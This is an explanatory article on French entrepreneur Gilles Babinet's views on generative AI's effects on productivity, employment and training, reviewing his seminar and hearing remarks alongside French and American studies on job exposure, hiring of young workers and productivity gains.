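# Gilles Babinet on AI's effects on work, productivity and inequality

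## Who is Gilles Babinet, and where has he spoken about AI and work?

Gilles Babinet (born 1967) is a French entrepreneur and author who has advised French governments on digital policy since 2011, with interruptions. From 2021 to 2025 he was co-president of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the government's advisory council on digital matters. During those years, generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request) reached the general public. Babinet took a position on whether it would raise productivity in the French economy, which jobs it would change and who might lose. His background is in business rather than economics, and his arguments rely heavily on how firms organise production.

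Babinet left school at 15 and passed the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving examination, at 20 as an independent candidate. In 1989 he founded the first of nine companies, Escalade Industrie, which did industrial work at height and had forty employees by the end of its first year. Musiwave, launched in 2000, sold ringtones and music for mobile phones, and the American firm Openwave bought it in 2006 for $139 million. Captain Dash, a later venture, combined a company's own data with outside data, such as weather and road traffic, on a single screen for managers. His later argument about AI is similar, in that it is largely about joining up data that firms keep apart. According to a 2024 photo caption from Bridgeman Images, he is also a co-founder of Urbantech Ventures, a venture capital fund for AI and the environment in infrastructure.

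Babinet's public career began with the CNNum, which the government created in April 2011. He was its first president, until 2012. That year Fleur Pellerin, the minister in charge of digital technology, made him France's "Digital Champion", the country's representative in a group set up by the European Union. He returned to the council as vice-president in 2018 and became co-president alongside Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles in February 2021. The press kit that the Conseil national du numérique (2021) issued for the council's renewal includes his biography.

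### Which roles he holds now

Babinet is no longer co-president of the CNNum, though several online biographies still say he is. On 12 June 2025 Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital technology, announced a successor body at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, Anne Bouverot, the special envoy for the AI Action Summit, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, took over from Babinet and Mercadal-Delasalles. Babinet's new job was to extend Café IA, a programme of public discussions about AI that the CNNum had started, to the whole country.

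The legal change came a little later. The French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council* dates the decree to 4 September 2025 and the appointment of members to 8 September. The new council has two co-chairs and fifteen members. The photo directory of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique shows all seventeen, and Babinet is not among them. So nothing the council has published on employment since September 2025 carries his name, though its website still hosts the old CNNum reports.

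His other titles are harder to date. HEC Paris' *Gilles Babinet*, an undated page, presents him as a member of the national committee on generative AI, but that committee delivered its report in March 2024. The same page describes the course he teaches there, "Machine Learning & Environment", which is about decarbonising the economy and has little to do with labour. The chairman of a parliamentary hearing introduced him as Digital Champion, a European role, in June 2025. A-Speakers' *Gilles Babinet*, a speaking agency's profile, also gives him this title in the present tense, but puts his council mandate in the past. The agency sells his keynotes, so its profile is weak evidence of an official post. "Former co-president of the CNNum" is the safe description, and his most recent documented public task is the Café IA mission.

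### What he wrote about work before generative AI

Babinet was writing about employment policy long before ChatGPT. On 3 November 2015, he published a column in the business daily *Les Echos* titled "Laissons les start-up faire concurrence à Pôle emploi" ("Let start-ups compete with Pôle emploi"), referring to the public job agency since renamed France Travail. As the title indicates, he thought new private firms should be free to compete with the state agency in helping people find work. This was an entrepreneur's answer to unemployment, and it contrasts with his much harsher comments about platforms nine years later.

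He also took part in two related reports by the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank. The first, in June 2017, argued that universities had to reform themselves to stay competitive in the digital era. The second, in March 2018, dealt with how to make the French social protection system (health, pension and unemployment insurance) fairer and better suited to everyone it covers. Training and social insurance both come up again in his remarks on AI. But the reports are collective texts, so they show what a working group agreed to sign, which may differ from what Babinet himself thought.

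The same caution applies to the CNNum's reports. The council gave the labour minister a report on work, employment and digital technology in January 2016, when Babinet was no longer its president and had not yet returned as vice-president, so it would be wrong to quote it as his view. In July 2020, two years after he became vice-president, the council published a report on working in the platform era, which is at best a text from a body he helped to lead.

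None of Babinet's own books has work as its declared subject. *L'Ère numérique, un nouvel âge de l'humanité* (2014) identifies education, healthcare, the state, knowledge and production as five areas that digital technology was disrupting. In 2016 he published a book advising established companies on how to transform themselves in an age of platforms, and in 2020 a guide to using digital tools in public policy. His 2024 book on AI, *Green IA*, is about the climate.

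### The seminar of February 2024

The fullest account of his views on generative AI and work comes from a seminar on 2 February 2024, about fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. Two research centres at Sciences Po, the Paris university for political and social science, organised it, Cevipof (politics) and the OFCE (economics). The seminar was the twelfth in a series on the political economy of Europe. OFCE's *L’intelligence artificielle* (2024) is the published record.

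There were four speakers. Céline Antonin, an economist at the OFCE and a member of France's national productivity council, opened with the research on productivity and jobs. Babinet followed with what the programme called the perspective of the actors, and argued that AI might bring the productivity gains that earlier digital tools had not delivered. David Forest, who teaches law at the Université Paris-I Panthéon-Sorbonne, covered the new European rules, and Winston Maxwell, a law professor at the engineering school Télécom Paris, covered digital sovereignty. Babinet spoke four more times in the general discussion, where he made some of his sharpest remarks.

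The document is a *compte rendu*, a third-person summary rather than a transcript. In it, Babinet recalls a famous dispute over digital technology and productivity between "Brennan Johnson" and "Anthony Gordon", who are almost certainly the American economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. They have argued about this for years, and the note-taker probably misheard their names. The text was still being written months after the event, since the pages on law mention a European regulation of 13 June 2024.

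So the phrasing can't be treated as his, apart from a few distinctive words that the summary puts in quotation marks. The figures need even more care, because Babinet's part has no footnotes, while Antonin's has four to named studies. According to the summary, for example, Babinet said that the cost to very small firms of complying with the GDPR, the European data protection law, took a full point off the EU's GDP. The summary gives no basis for the number. He may have named a source when he spoke, but readers of the summary can't check, so it is sensible to treat such numbers as illustrations of his argument.

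### What he said in 2025

On 4 June 2025, eight days before the government announced the end of the CNNum, Babinet appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) is a much better document than the earlier record because it gives the speakers' words in the first person, but it is much less useful on jobs because the hearing was about the threat that digital technology poses to Western democracies. Babinet opened by admitting that he had long been wrong to believe the internet would strengthen democracy. He blamed the advertising model of social networks, which rewards traffic over the quality of debate.

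Two of his replies touch on social and economic policy. Asked why Europe has no social networks of its own, he pointed to a shortage of capital and said that France should consider funded pensions, in which workers' contributions are invested, along with a single European capital market. Funded pensions would be a large change for France, where today's workers pay for most of today's pensions. He conceded to another deputy that many people struggle to afford internet access, and referred her to his work on digital poverty.

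He also told the committee that two days earlier, at an inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors, he had said democracy could not survive in social networks as they now stand. Hostile users took the sentence out of context, he said, and thousands of comments portrayed him as an enemy of democracy. His experience is a reason to quote him carefully, especially where the only record is someone else's summary.

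### Productivity, jobs and hours

Babinet's claims about AI use a few terms from economics that are easy to confuse. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Substitution* means AI does a task that a worker used to do, and *augmentation* means AI helps a worker do more or better work in the same time. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

A hypothetical paralegal works 35 hours a week, spends 20 of them drafting and finishes 20 documents. If an AI tool halves the drafting time, the same 20 documents take 25 hours, so output per hour rises from 0.57 documents to 0.8, a gain of 40%. The gain is smaller than the 100% rise in drafting speed because the tool doesn't shorten the other 15 hours of phone calls, filing and meetings. Halving the drafting time is a little generous. At the seminar, Antonin cited an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney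 Zhang in which AI cut the time graduates needed for writing tasks by 40%. At that rate, the paralegal saves 8 hours and productivity rises by about 30%.

Drafting takes up more than half of this paralegal's week, so the job is highly exposed. Antonin also cited an estimate that about 20% of workers could see at least half of their tasks affected by large language models, and the paralegal would be among them. High exposure alone doesn't determine what happens to the job. The tool substitutes for the paralegal on one task when it writes the first draft, but it also augments the paralegal in the job as a whole if the hours saved go to checking more case law.

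Now suppose that the firm employs seven such paralegals. It can use the saved time in at least three ways.

| What the firm does | Paralegals | Hours each per week | Documents per week | Documents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool | 7 | 35 | 140 | 0.57 |
| Cuts staff | 5 | 35 | 140 | 0.8 |
| Takes on more work | 7 | 35 | 196 | 0.8 |
| Shortens the week | 7 | 25 | 140 | 0.8 |

Productivity is identical in the last three rows, so a forecast of higher productivity isn't enough to predict employment. Much depends on how the firm's clients respond to lower prices. Suppose wages are the firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on, so that a document costs clients about 29% less. If they order 40% more documents, all seven paralegals keep their jobs and their hours. If they order only 10% more, the firm needs five and a half paralegals. If the lower price brings in many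 people who could never afford a lawyer before, the firm may have to hire. Economists call the responsiveness of demand to price the price elasticity of demand. In this example, jobs grow when it is above one and shrink when it is below one.

The shorter week depends on who keeps the gain. Seven people working 25 hours for their old weekly pay earn 40% more per hour, which leaves the firm no saving to pass on to clients or keep as profit. Few employers would choose that unprompted, so it would normally take bargaining or a law. Mireille Elbaum, an economist who spoke from the floor at the seminar, raised the same issue when she asked who bears the costs of adjustment and how firms share the value.

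Direction générale du Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, calls AI's net effect on employment across the economy uncertain, because AI could replace workers but its productivity gains could also stimulate demand for labour. The French public is gloomier. In a 2025 survey that the paper cites, 62% said that AI puts jobs at risk. In the French edition, the Direction générale du Trésor (2026) judges the effect on total employment to be fairly small so far. It also separates threatened jobs, in which AI could take over a significant share of the tasks, from enhanced jobs, in which AI would free workers for higher-value tasks. It does not predict that the threatened jobs will disappear.

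## Why does he think AI could raise productivity when earlier digital tools did not?

Babinet told the Sciences Po seminar in February 2024 that his field faced a frustrating paradox. People talked of a digital revolution, but he could see no productivity gain in the economy since the late 1990s, and in his view there is no revolution without one. He thought AI might finally raise productivity because it can connect stages of production that firms have long run separately.

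The American economist Robert Solow described the same puzzle in 1987, when he remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But Babinet's version fits France better than the United States. Between 1997 and 2019, according to the Direction générale du Trésor, output per hour grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in France, a gap of about 14% over the period. The sectors that produce digital technology or use it intensively added 0.8 points a year to the American lead, while France did slightly better in the rest of the economy. So American firms did gain from digital tools. But Cette and Chaney (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle*, describe the gains from computers and networks as weak or even negligible in the great majority of advanced countries.

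### The quarrel between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Babinet placed his argument within the dispute between Brynjolfsson and Gordon. Gordon thinks the rapid growth of the twentieth century was an exception. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern chemistry transformed life in a way that can happen only once. Computers raised productivity growth in the United States for only about ten years, until around 2004. On this view, weak productivity growth is normal, and nobody should expect AI to change it much.

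Brynjolfsson thinks the gains are real but take time to appear. A firm that spends a year retraining staff and rebuilding its software records the cost immediately, but the statistics mostly leave out the know-how it gains. Measured productivity therefore falls before it rises, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. In a 2002 paper based on evidence from individual firms and cited in Les Echos' *AI* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Timothy Bresnahan and Lorin Hitt found that computers raised productivity most in firms that also reorganised work and launched new products.

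Babinet is clearly closer to Brynjolfsson. According to the OFCE summary, he added that even Gordon accepts something is probably happening with AI.

### Why six months is too short

Babinet argued at the seminar that a technology raises productivity only when society changes around it. The combustion engine took fifty years to go from invention to general use, he said, and people's skills always take a long time to build. Ville de Paris' *Auditions d’acteurs du secteur de l’intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024) quotes him giving the dates seven weeks later at a hearing at Paris city hall, with the engine in 1859 and the arrival of the Ford car in many countries in 1908. He concluded at the seminar that nobody can judge AI's effect on productivity over six months. The tools that researchers measure today will also be out of date by the time firms have adapted to them.

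Electricity is the better-documented case. CEPR (2023) puts the delay at 20 to 40 years from electricity's appearance in the 1880s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners crowded the machines around it, often on several floors. Many first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then spread the machines out on one floor in the order of the work.

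History supports Babinet's claim that productivity gains from new technology are delayed, but it is weaker evidence for what AI will do. Ford's reorganisation split work into ever narrower steps, and Babinet expects AI to reverse this. The delay argument is also hard to disprove, since a believer can always explain missing gains by saying that more time is needed. Antonin, who spoke before Babinet at the seminar, pointed out that productivity generally dips while workers learn a new technology, but that researchers were seeing gains from AI unusually quickly.

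AI is spreading faster than the car did. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, conducted between February and April 2026. It found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, little more than three years after ChatGPT came out. Babinet had identified part of the reason in Paris, where he said that accessibility makes a technology real. Any long delay this time will come from reorganising firms, because most of them already have the tools.

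### Joining the stages of production

Babinet's theory of the reorganisation starts from Taylorism, the practice of dividing work into specialised steps and managing each one separately. He thinks that era is ending and that value now comes from understanding the whole process. The firm that coordinates the process gains at the expense of the firms that perform its parts, a shift he calls platformisation. In his view, friction between the parts wastes time and material, and AI reduces it by joining their data, which he calls "soudure" (welding).

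His main example was steel. By 2030, he said, a significant share of steelmakers' value will come from recycling, so they will have to track steel through its entire life cycle. The summary adds a rate of 60% without explaining what it measures. The example is a good one, though he may not have had time to explain why. Scrap often contains copper from wiring and motors, which steelmakers can't easily remove and which can make the new steel crack. A mill that knows where each load came from can keep the clean scrap for car bodies and use the rest for reinforcing bars. The mill has to get that information from carmakers, dismantlers and scrap dealers.

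He also mentioned Dunkirk, where heavy industry clusters around the port and the task is to combine neighbouring companies' data. One plant's waste heat, for instance, is much more useful to a neighbouring plant that knows when it will arrive and how much there will be. More generally, according to the publisher's description of Babinet's *Green IA*, AI's great strength is that it can handle complexity by making trade-offs cheaply.

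Babinet argued that older software couldn't do the job of joining data because this normally requires an API, a standard interface through which one program requests data from another, and APIs are very complicated to build. Large language models let firms avoid this difficulty because they can handle large amounts of loose, unspecialised data. For example, a steelmaker might file a delivery under a coil number, the haulier under a trip number and the car factory under a part number. A language model can read all three databases and suggest which entries match, a task that would otherwise take people weeks.

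In Paris, though, he said the state had gained no productivity because it had no APIs, no common data categories and no digital identity, and everyone had improvised separately. He said the administration needed coherence and discipline for AI to work. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can skip the work of joining data. They probably make that work easier but not unnecessary, since someone still has to check the matches when a wrong one could put the wrong steel in a car.

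His weather example has a similar problem. According to the summary, Babinet said that language models beat weather forecasts by processing large amounts of loose data. AI does beat conventional forecasts on many measures, but the leading systems are specialised models trained on weather data. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network but not a language model. It learned from about four decades of weather records and outperformed the main European forecasting system on 90% of the measures its developers tested. Those records weren't loose, because meteorologists had already spent decades combining readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations into one consistent grid.

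### The load factor of a car

In the discussion, Babinet described a second way AI could raise productivity. He said that industrial economies use their capital very little, and estimated that a service company's offices are in use 10% of the time and a car 6%. AI could greatly increase that share, for example through driverless cars that people use by subscription.

A car with a load factor of 6% runs for about 1.4 hours a day. At 30% it would run for 7.2 hours, five times as long, so in principle twenty shared cars could replace a hundred private ones.

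In practice, people want cars at the same time. If 25 of the hundred households drive at half past eight in the morning, the town needs 25 cars instead of twenty, and the load factor can't go above 24% unless people travel more or share rides. Shared cars also drive empty between passengers and wear out sooner. The table is based on a hypothetical car that costs €30,000, averages 30 km/h and lasts for ten years or 250,000 km, whichever comes first.

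| | Private car, 6% | Shared car, 30% | Shared car, 30%, a third of hours empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours driven per day | 1.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Hours with a passenger per day | 1.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Years until scrapped | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Purchase cost per passenger hour | €5.71 | €3.60 | €5.40 |

With five times the use, the cost per hour falls by only 37%, because the car reaches its mileage limit in just over three years. Empty trips then cancel most of that saving. Sharing would still save parking space and tie up less money at any one time, but the fivefold figure overstates its benefits.

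There is a bigger difficulty, which is that a higher load factor doesn't necessarily mean higher labour productivity. An identity shows why:

output per hour worked = capital per hour worked × output per unit of capital

If a taxi firm carries the same passengers with half the cars and the same drivers, output per car doubles, the number of cars per hour worked halves, and output per hour worked stays the same. Driverless cars would raise output per hour worked, but that gain would come from replacing the driver. Similarly, an office full of people working 35 hours a week is in use for only 21% of the week's 168 hours, and raising that share would mean working in shifts. Fitting more staff into less space saves rent but doesn't help anyone process more files. The return on capital matters to investors, and the money saved can pay for other things, but the stagnation Babinet started from is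 in output per hour worked.

### Who would share the data?

David Forest, the lawyer on the panel, objected that the data Babinet wants to combine often fall under different legal regimes. Records about drivers are personal data, for example, while a supplier's production costs may be business secrets. Forest asked how anyone could make these regimes compatible and who would own the combined data. He singled out carbon tracing as something that could expose business secrets, which is awkward for Babinet because tracing materials is central to his steel example.

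Babinet described subcontracting as a model that creates value from one side knowing more than the other. In his new model both sides see the same information, so firms have to pool their data, and he conceded that persuading them is a challenge for behavioural economics. It may be harder than that suggests. A subcontractor that shows a customer its costs and idle machines can expect a tougher negotiation the next year, so refusing is often rational. Some contract or public rule would have to protect the subcontractor.

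French firms report this kind of obstacle. Genre and Parpais found that 27% of those already using AI cite regulatory barriers such as data protection and confidentiality, and 17% cite incompatibility with their existing equipment or software. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, compared firms in twelve euro-area countries and found markedly lower AI adoption in France, a gap that neither firm size nor industry explains. French firms were less likely than others to blame a lack of AI skills and more likely to blame concerns about data, privacy and ethics.

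### Where France should specialise

In his *Les Echos* column of 13 May 2024, Babinet applied the argument to industrial strategy. CNFPT's *3ème concours d’administrateur territorial* (2025), an exam file for future senior local officials, reprints the column in full. He gave France little or no chance of producing a leader in general-purpose AI, because it invests five to six times less per inhabitant than the United States, or about thirty times less in total. (In Paris in March, he had said twenty times less in total.) He thought copying American search engines or chatbots would be a mistake.

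He wanted France to specialise in applying AI to the environment. France has global companies in water, waste and electricity, such as Veolia, Suez, EDF and Schneider, as well as strong AI research and citizens who care about the climate. He also saw its centralised regulation as an advantage, because environmental services need regulators and innovators to work closely together. He argued that American green-technology funds disappointed their investors in the 2000s partly because the federal authorities couldn't get the states to adopt common standards. He warned that if the French companies do nothing, platform companies will come between them and their customers.

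This fits his theory, since recycling, water and power grids all involve many firms whose data someone would have to combine. But he was wrong to call the field unexplored. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, had already named the environment as one of four priority sectors in his 2018 report to the government on AI, extracts of which are in the same exam file. Villani also proposed that each sector pool its data on a platform, possibly with the state as a trusted third party, which is a more practical answer to the sharing problem than anything in the column. Even if such projects succeeded, they might not raise measured productivity, because output per hour mostly leaves out benefits such as cleaner air and lower emissions.

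### Do faster tasks become more output?

The best recent test comes from software, where AI has greatly sped up individual tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30% (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so users may not have wanted much of the extra software.

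The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain, as with the paralegal's phone calls and meetings. If coding takes 36 of the 100 hours a team spends on a release and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the release still takes 77 hours, so the team can ship only 30% more.

This is good evidence for Babinet's idea that speeding up one stage does little if the others stay the same. It is less encouraging about his remedy of connecting data, because software teams already keep their code, tests and bug reports in connected systems. Human judgement or a lack of customers is more likely to hold them back, and connecting data won't fix either.

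In France, Genre and Parpais found that 31% of firms using generative AI had seen a productivity gain, and only 6% a significant one. Of these firms, 74% mainly use it in support functions such as administration and marketing, and 14% mainly in production. The sectors that most often build AI into production, especially information and communication, also report gains most often. Genre and Parpais think gains may depend more on how firms integrate AI than on whether they adopt it, which is close to Babinet's view, but they say this needs further study.

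Older, predictive AI needs structured data and more integration work, and in their figures 41% of its users report a gain, ten points more than for generative AI. That supports Babinet's emphasis on joining data and counts against his hope that language models can avoid that work. The evidence is weak, because the firms that use predictive AI tend to be larger and more digitally advanced, and all these answers are managers' own impressions. Of the firms that use AI or plan to in 2026, 60% expect gains within three years. However, Atlantico's *IA et entreprises françaises, pourquoi le décrochage persiste et comment y remédier* (November 2026) still reported that AI had not transformed French productivity.

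Cette and Chaney compare two forecasts for whole economies that are very far apart. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add about 0.5% to productivity over ten years. The French government's AI commission, led by Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, estimated about 10%. A worker who produces €60 an hour today would produce €60.30 under the first forecast and €66 under the second. Babinet was a member of the commission, which made its estimate collectively.

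The methods explain much of the gap. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over by the average saving on each. This leaves out most of what firms might gain by reorganising, which is the effect Babinet is counting on. The commission assumed that AI would match the average gain from electricity and computing, and so assumed that effect would occur. Both estimates date from the spring of 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Cette and Chaney themselves judged that AI's effect will probably be positive, but that its size and duration are highly uncertain.

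## Which jobs does he expect to change, and what training does he call for?

At a Sciences Po seminar in February 2024, Babinet said that studies of AI's effects on work contradicted one another, according to the OFCE summary. Some found that the least productive workers catch up, while others concluded that AI would mostly affect highly qualified people, such as specialised lawyers. Low-skilled tasks such as delivery would not pass to robots any time soon. He gave no forecast of how many jobs AI would destroy or create. He listed training first among four challenges that AI raises.

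The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because the catching-up effect is among workers who do the same job, while the claim about lawyers and couriers compares different jobs. AI could easily help a weak lawyer catch up with a strong one and still change lawyers' work far more than couriers'.

### Two studies of who catches up

Just before Babinet spoke, Antonin had described the main evidence for catching up. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software to small firms. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore those replies. Because agents received the tool at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

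Agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled gained about 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The researchers think this is because the assistant was trained on the company's past chats, so it passed the best agents' habits on to the others. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

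Noy and Zhang's writing experiment was cleaner but used shorter tasks. They asked 453 graduates in fields such as marketing, consulting and human resources to write two documents typical of their work, for example a press release or a delicate email. After the first document, they gave a random half access to ChatGPT. Those people took 40% less time over the second document, and evaluators from the same professions gave their texts better marks. People who had done badly on the first document improved most. But each task took less than half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular client or firm, so it was easier than most office work.

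Cutting the time per document by 40% raises output per hour by 67%. Someone who needed 100 minutes per document now needs 60, and so writes ten documents in the time six used to take.

Later experiments also found gains. In *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l'emploi ?*, the French edition of the Treasury paper, Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026) cite a 26% gain for software developers. They add that most such results may be too low, because newer models outperform the ones tested. Babinet made the same point in 2024.

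The results are more mixed for highly qualified people. Café IA's teaching module *IA & Travail* (2025) describes an American study of medical diagnosis in which a language model working alone was right 90% of the time and doctors alone 74%. Doctors who could consult the model were right only 76% of the time, because they tended to prefer their own judgement.

### Lawyers, couriers and office clerks

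Babinet's example of specialised lawyers holds up if "affected" means that their work will change. Chopard and colleagues reproduce a chart by the economist Antonin Bergeaud that plots French occupations by their exposure to AI and by how easily AI could replace the worker. In it, telemarketers are the most exposed and the most replaceable. Lawyers, architects and doctors are also exposed, but AI is more likely to complement them.

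The Café IA module describes a legal department of 300 people whose staff could spend up to six hours a day answering emails. Colleagues often gave up waiting for a reply and drafted their own contracts, which was legally risky. A chatbot took over the most common questions and at first worked as the department wanted. But the lawyers then felt cut off from the rest of the company, because answering those emails had kept them in touch with it.

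Their assistants may be at greater risk. *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) records a round table on AI and jobs held by the National Assembly's social affairs committee in April 2026. Olivier Fayssat, a member of parliament, predicted there that only one in ten notaries' clerks would remain. He said a notary's office with one clerk instead of ten would not suddenly have ten times as many deeds to process. Simon Bunel, an economist at the Banque de France, partly agreed. He said firms that adopt AI can often grow by winning customers from competitors, but that this doesn't necessarily work in a purely domestic market such as notarial services. The paralegals' firm had the same problem when lower prices brought in too few new clients.

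Chopard and colleagues agree with Babinet that physical tasks such as delivery are less exposed for now. However, software can greatly change a manual job without a robot taking it over. The Café IA module describes the sociologist David Gaborieau's research on order pickers in supermarket warehouses. The pickers used to decide how to stack a pallet. From the 1990s, warehouses introduced headsets that dictated each parcel in turn, which sped up the work, increased muscle and joint problems, and made it hard to build a balanced pallet. The system reports an error if a worker says "bonjour" to a colleague.

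This fits poorly with Babinet's claim that AI is ending the age of Taylorism. At the round table, Axelle Arquié, an economist at the CEPII, a public research centre on the world economy, cited another sociologist, Juan Sebastián Carbonell, who speaks of "augmented Taylorism". He means jobs in which AI does the valuable part and a person only checks the result. Arquié thought this applied to translators, lawyers and consultants.

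Babinet's examples leave out office support staff, the group that looks most vulnerable. Antonin had told the same seminar that AI could replace office workers in particular, and that the risk seemed to be mainly in mid-level jobs. A later French ranking by economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France, reported by Loupia (2026) in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, supports her view. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff come top among the roughly 4.5 million employees most exposed to generative AI.

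He was probably wise not to put a number on the jobs at risk. Estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI run from 5% to 60%, according to Chopard and colleagues, and earlier predictions of mass job losses have not come true. In 2013, two Oxford researchers judged that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. The figures also change quickly as the tools improve. A 2026 study that Arquié co-wrote estimated that generative AI could automate 3.8% of French work now and up to 16.3% within two to five years.

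### Fewer young people hired

Chopard and colleagues see no clear effect on total employment, partly because firms that adopt AI tend to grow and create more jobs than they cut. Some of that growth may come at the expense of competitors that don't use AI. The clearest warning sign is among people starting work, whom Babinet didn't mention in his talk.

In the United States, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers between November 2022 and July 2025. *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants*, an article on the French site Developpez, gives a figure of 19% from Stanford research. A Danish study covering 2023 and 2024 found no such effect.

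This seems to clash with the call-centre study, which Brynjolfsson also worked on, because if AI helps beginners most, firms should want more of them. But a firm whose beginners each do a third more work may need fewer of them, and AI is also good at the rule-based tasks that firms usually give to juniors. AI may therefore make it harder for beginners to find a job, even though it helps those who already have one catch up with experienced colleagues.

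France shows a similar pattern. Insee (2026), the national statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has been falling for two years while the sector's value added has risen, and that the drop in employment appears to affect mainly young people entering the field. In computer services as a whole, employment fell by 3% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. It fell among people under 30 and rose among older workers. Insee doesn't show that AI was the cause. The French economy was also weakening, which usually hurts young people first because more of them are on temporary contracts.

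The most detailed French evidence comes from the Banque de France and LIFT, a research laboratory on the future of work at HEC Paris. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, it shows that firms are hiring about 75,000 fewer people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts each year in the occupations most exposed to AI. The figure made headlines in October 2026, and the headline of Rahmoune (2026), *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, wrongly described it as 75,000 permanent contracts destroyed by AI each year.

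The researchers started from France Travail's official directory of occupations and skills. They used a language model to assess how well AI could do different tasks, based on the expertise required and how much the work depended on physical presence or human contact. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) puts the number of occupations at more than 1,500. Text-processing operators, translators and journalists are among the most exposed. The researchers then used administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 to compare hiring and departures in the most and least exposed occupations.

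| Workers aged 21 to 29, change since November 2022 | Permanent hires | Permanent contracts ending |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed occupations | −28% | −23% |
| Least exposed occupations | −7.5% | −6% |

The comparison is meant to remove the effects of whatever changed across the whole economy. If hiring in exposed occupations had followed the trend in other occupations, an employer that made 1,000 hires before ChatGPT would now make 925. It makes 720, and AI may account for the difference of 205.

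This works only if nothing else hit the exposed occupations harder than other occupations after 2022. That is a big assumption, because interest rates rose sharply at about the same time and technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom. The result also depends on how researchers measure exposure. Chopard and colleagues cite an American comparison of several exposure indices, in which only two showed a significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

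A drop in hiring also doesn't mean an equal drop in jobs, because fewer people are leaving. Suppose an occupation used to hire 1,000 young people a year and lose 1,000. With the changes in the table, it hires 720 and loses 770, so it shrinks by 50 a year although hiring has dropped by 280. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. The headline was wrong, although young graduates may still struggle to find a first job.

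The effect may still grow. In the Banque de France survey of early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expect AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

### Why training comes first

The other three challenges on Babinet's list were the reorganisation of production, a European competition policy with political backing, and keeping markets efficient. The summary doesn't explain why training comes first, whom he wanted to train, in what, or who would pay. The most likely reason for putting it first is that, as he points out, human capital (people's skills and knowledge) is slow to form. The Café IA module quotes him listing human capital among the conditions AI needs to work, along with money and a widespread culture of the technology.

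Some French evidence suggests that slow adjustment reduces the gains from automation. Chopard and colleagues cite simulations by the economist Léonard Bocquet in which French industry adopts robots on a massive scale. The time workers take to move into other jobs reduces the benefit by 40%.

AI tools change so fast that a two-year course built around one of them could be obsolete before the students finish. Antonin was more specific than Babinet about what to teach. She wanted initial education to prepare people for the creative part of work, and asked whether they should keep learning languages and computing even when AI can supply the answers. At the round table, Bunel warned that workers might have to reinvent themselves completely every ten years, which would require a very different system of adult training.

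Badly designed training can also make results worse. In 2023, researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere tested 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. On creative and writing tasks, AI helped a great deal, and the weaker consultants almost caught up with the stronger ones. On a business problem the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. Perhaps the introduction made them trust the tool more. The Café IA module describes the experiment but leaves out this result, which is a pity in a document about learning to use AI at work.

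### What Café IA teaches

Café IA is the closest thing to a training policy that Babinet has run. In *IA : la voie citoyenne* (2025), published by the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the council's secretary-general, Jean Cattan, says that the CNNum started the Café IA discussions in 2024. Babinet was co-president at the time, but they may or may not have been his idea. His responsibility is clearer from June 2025, when he took on the task of extending Café IA.

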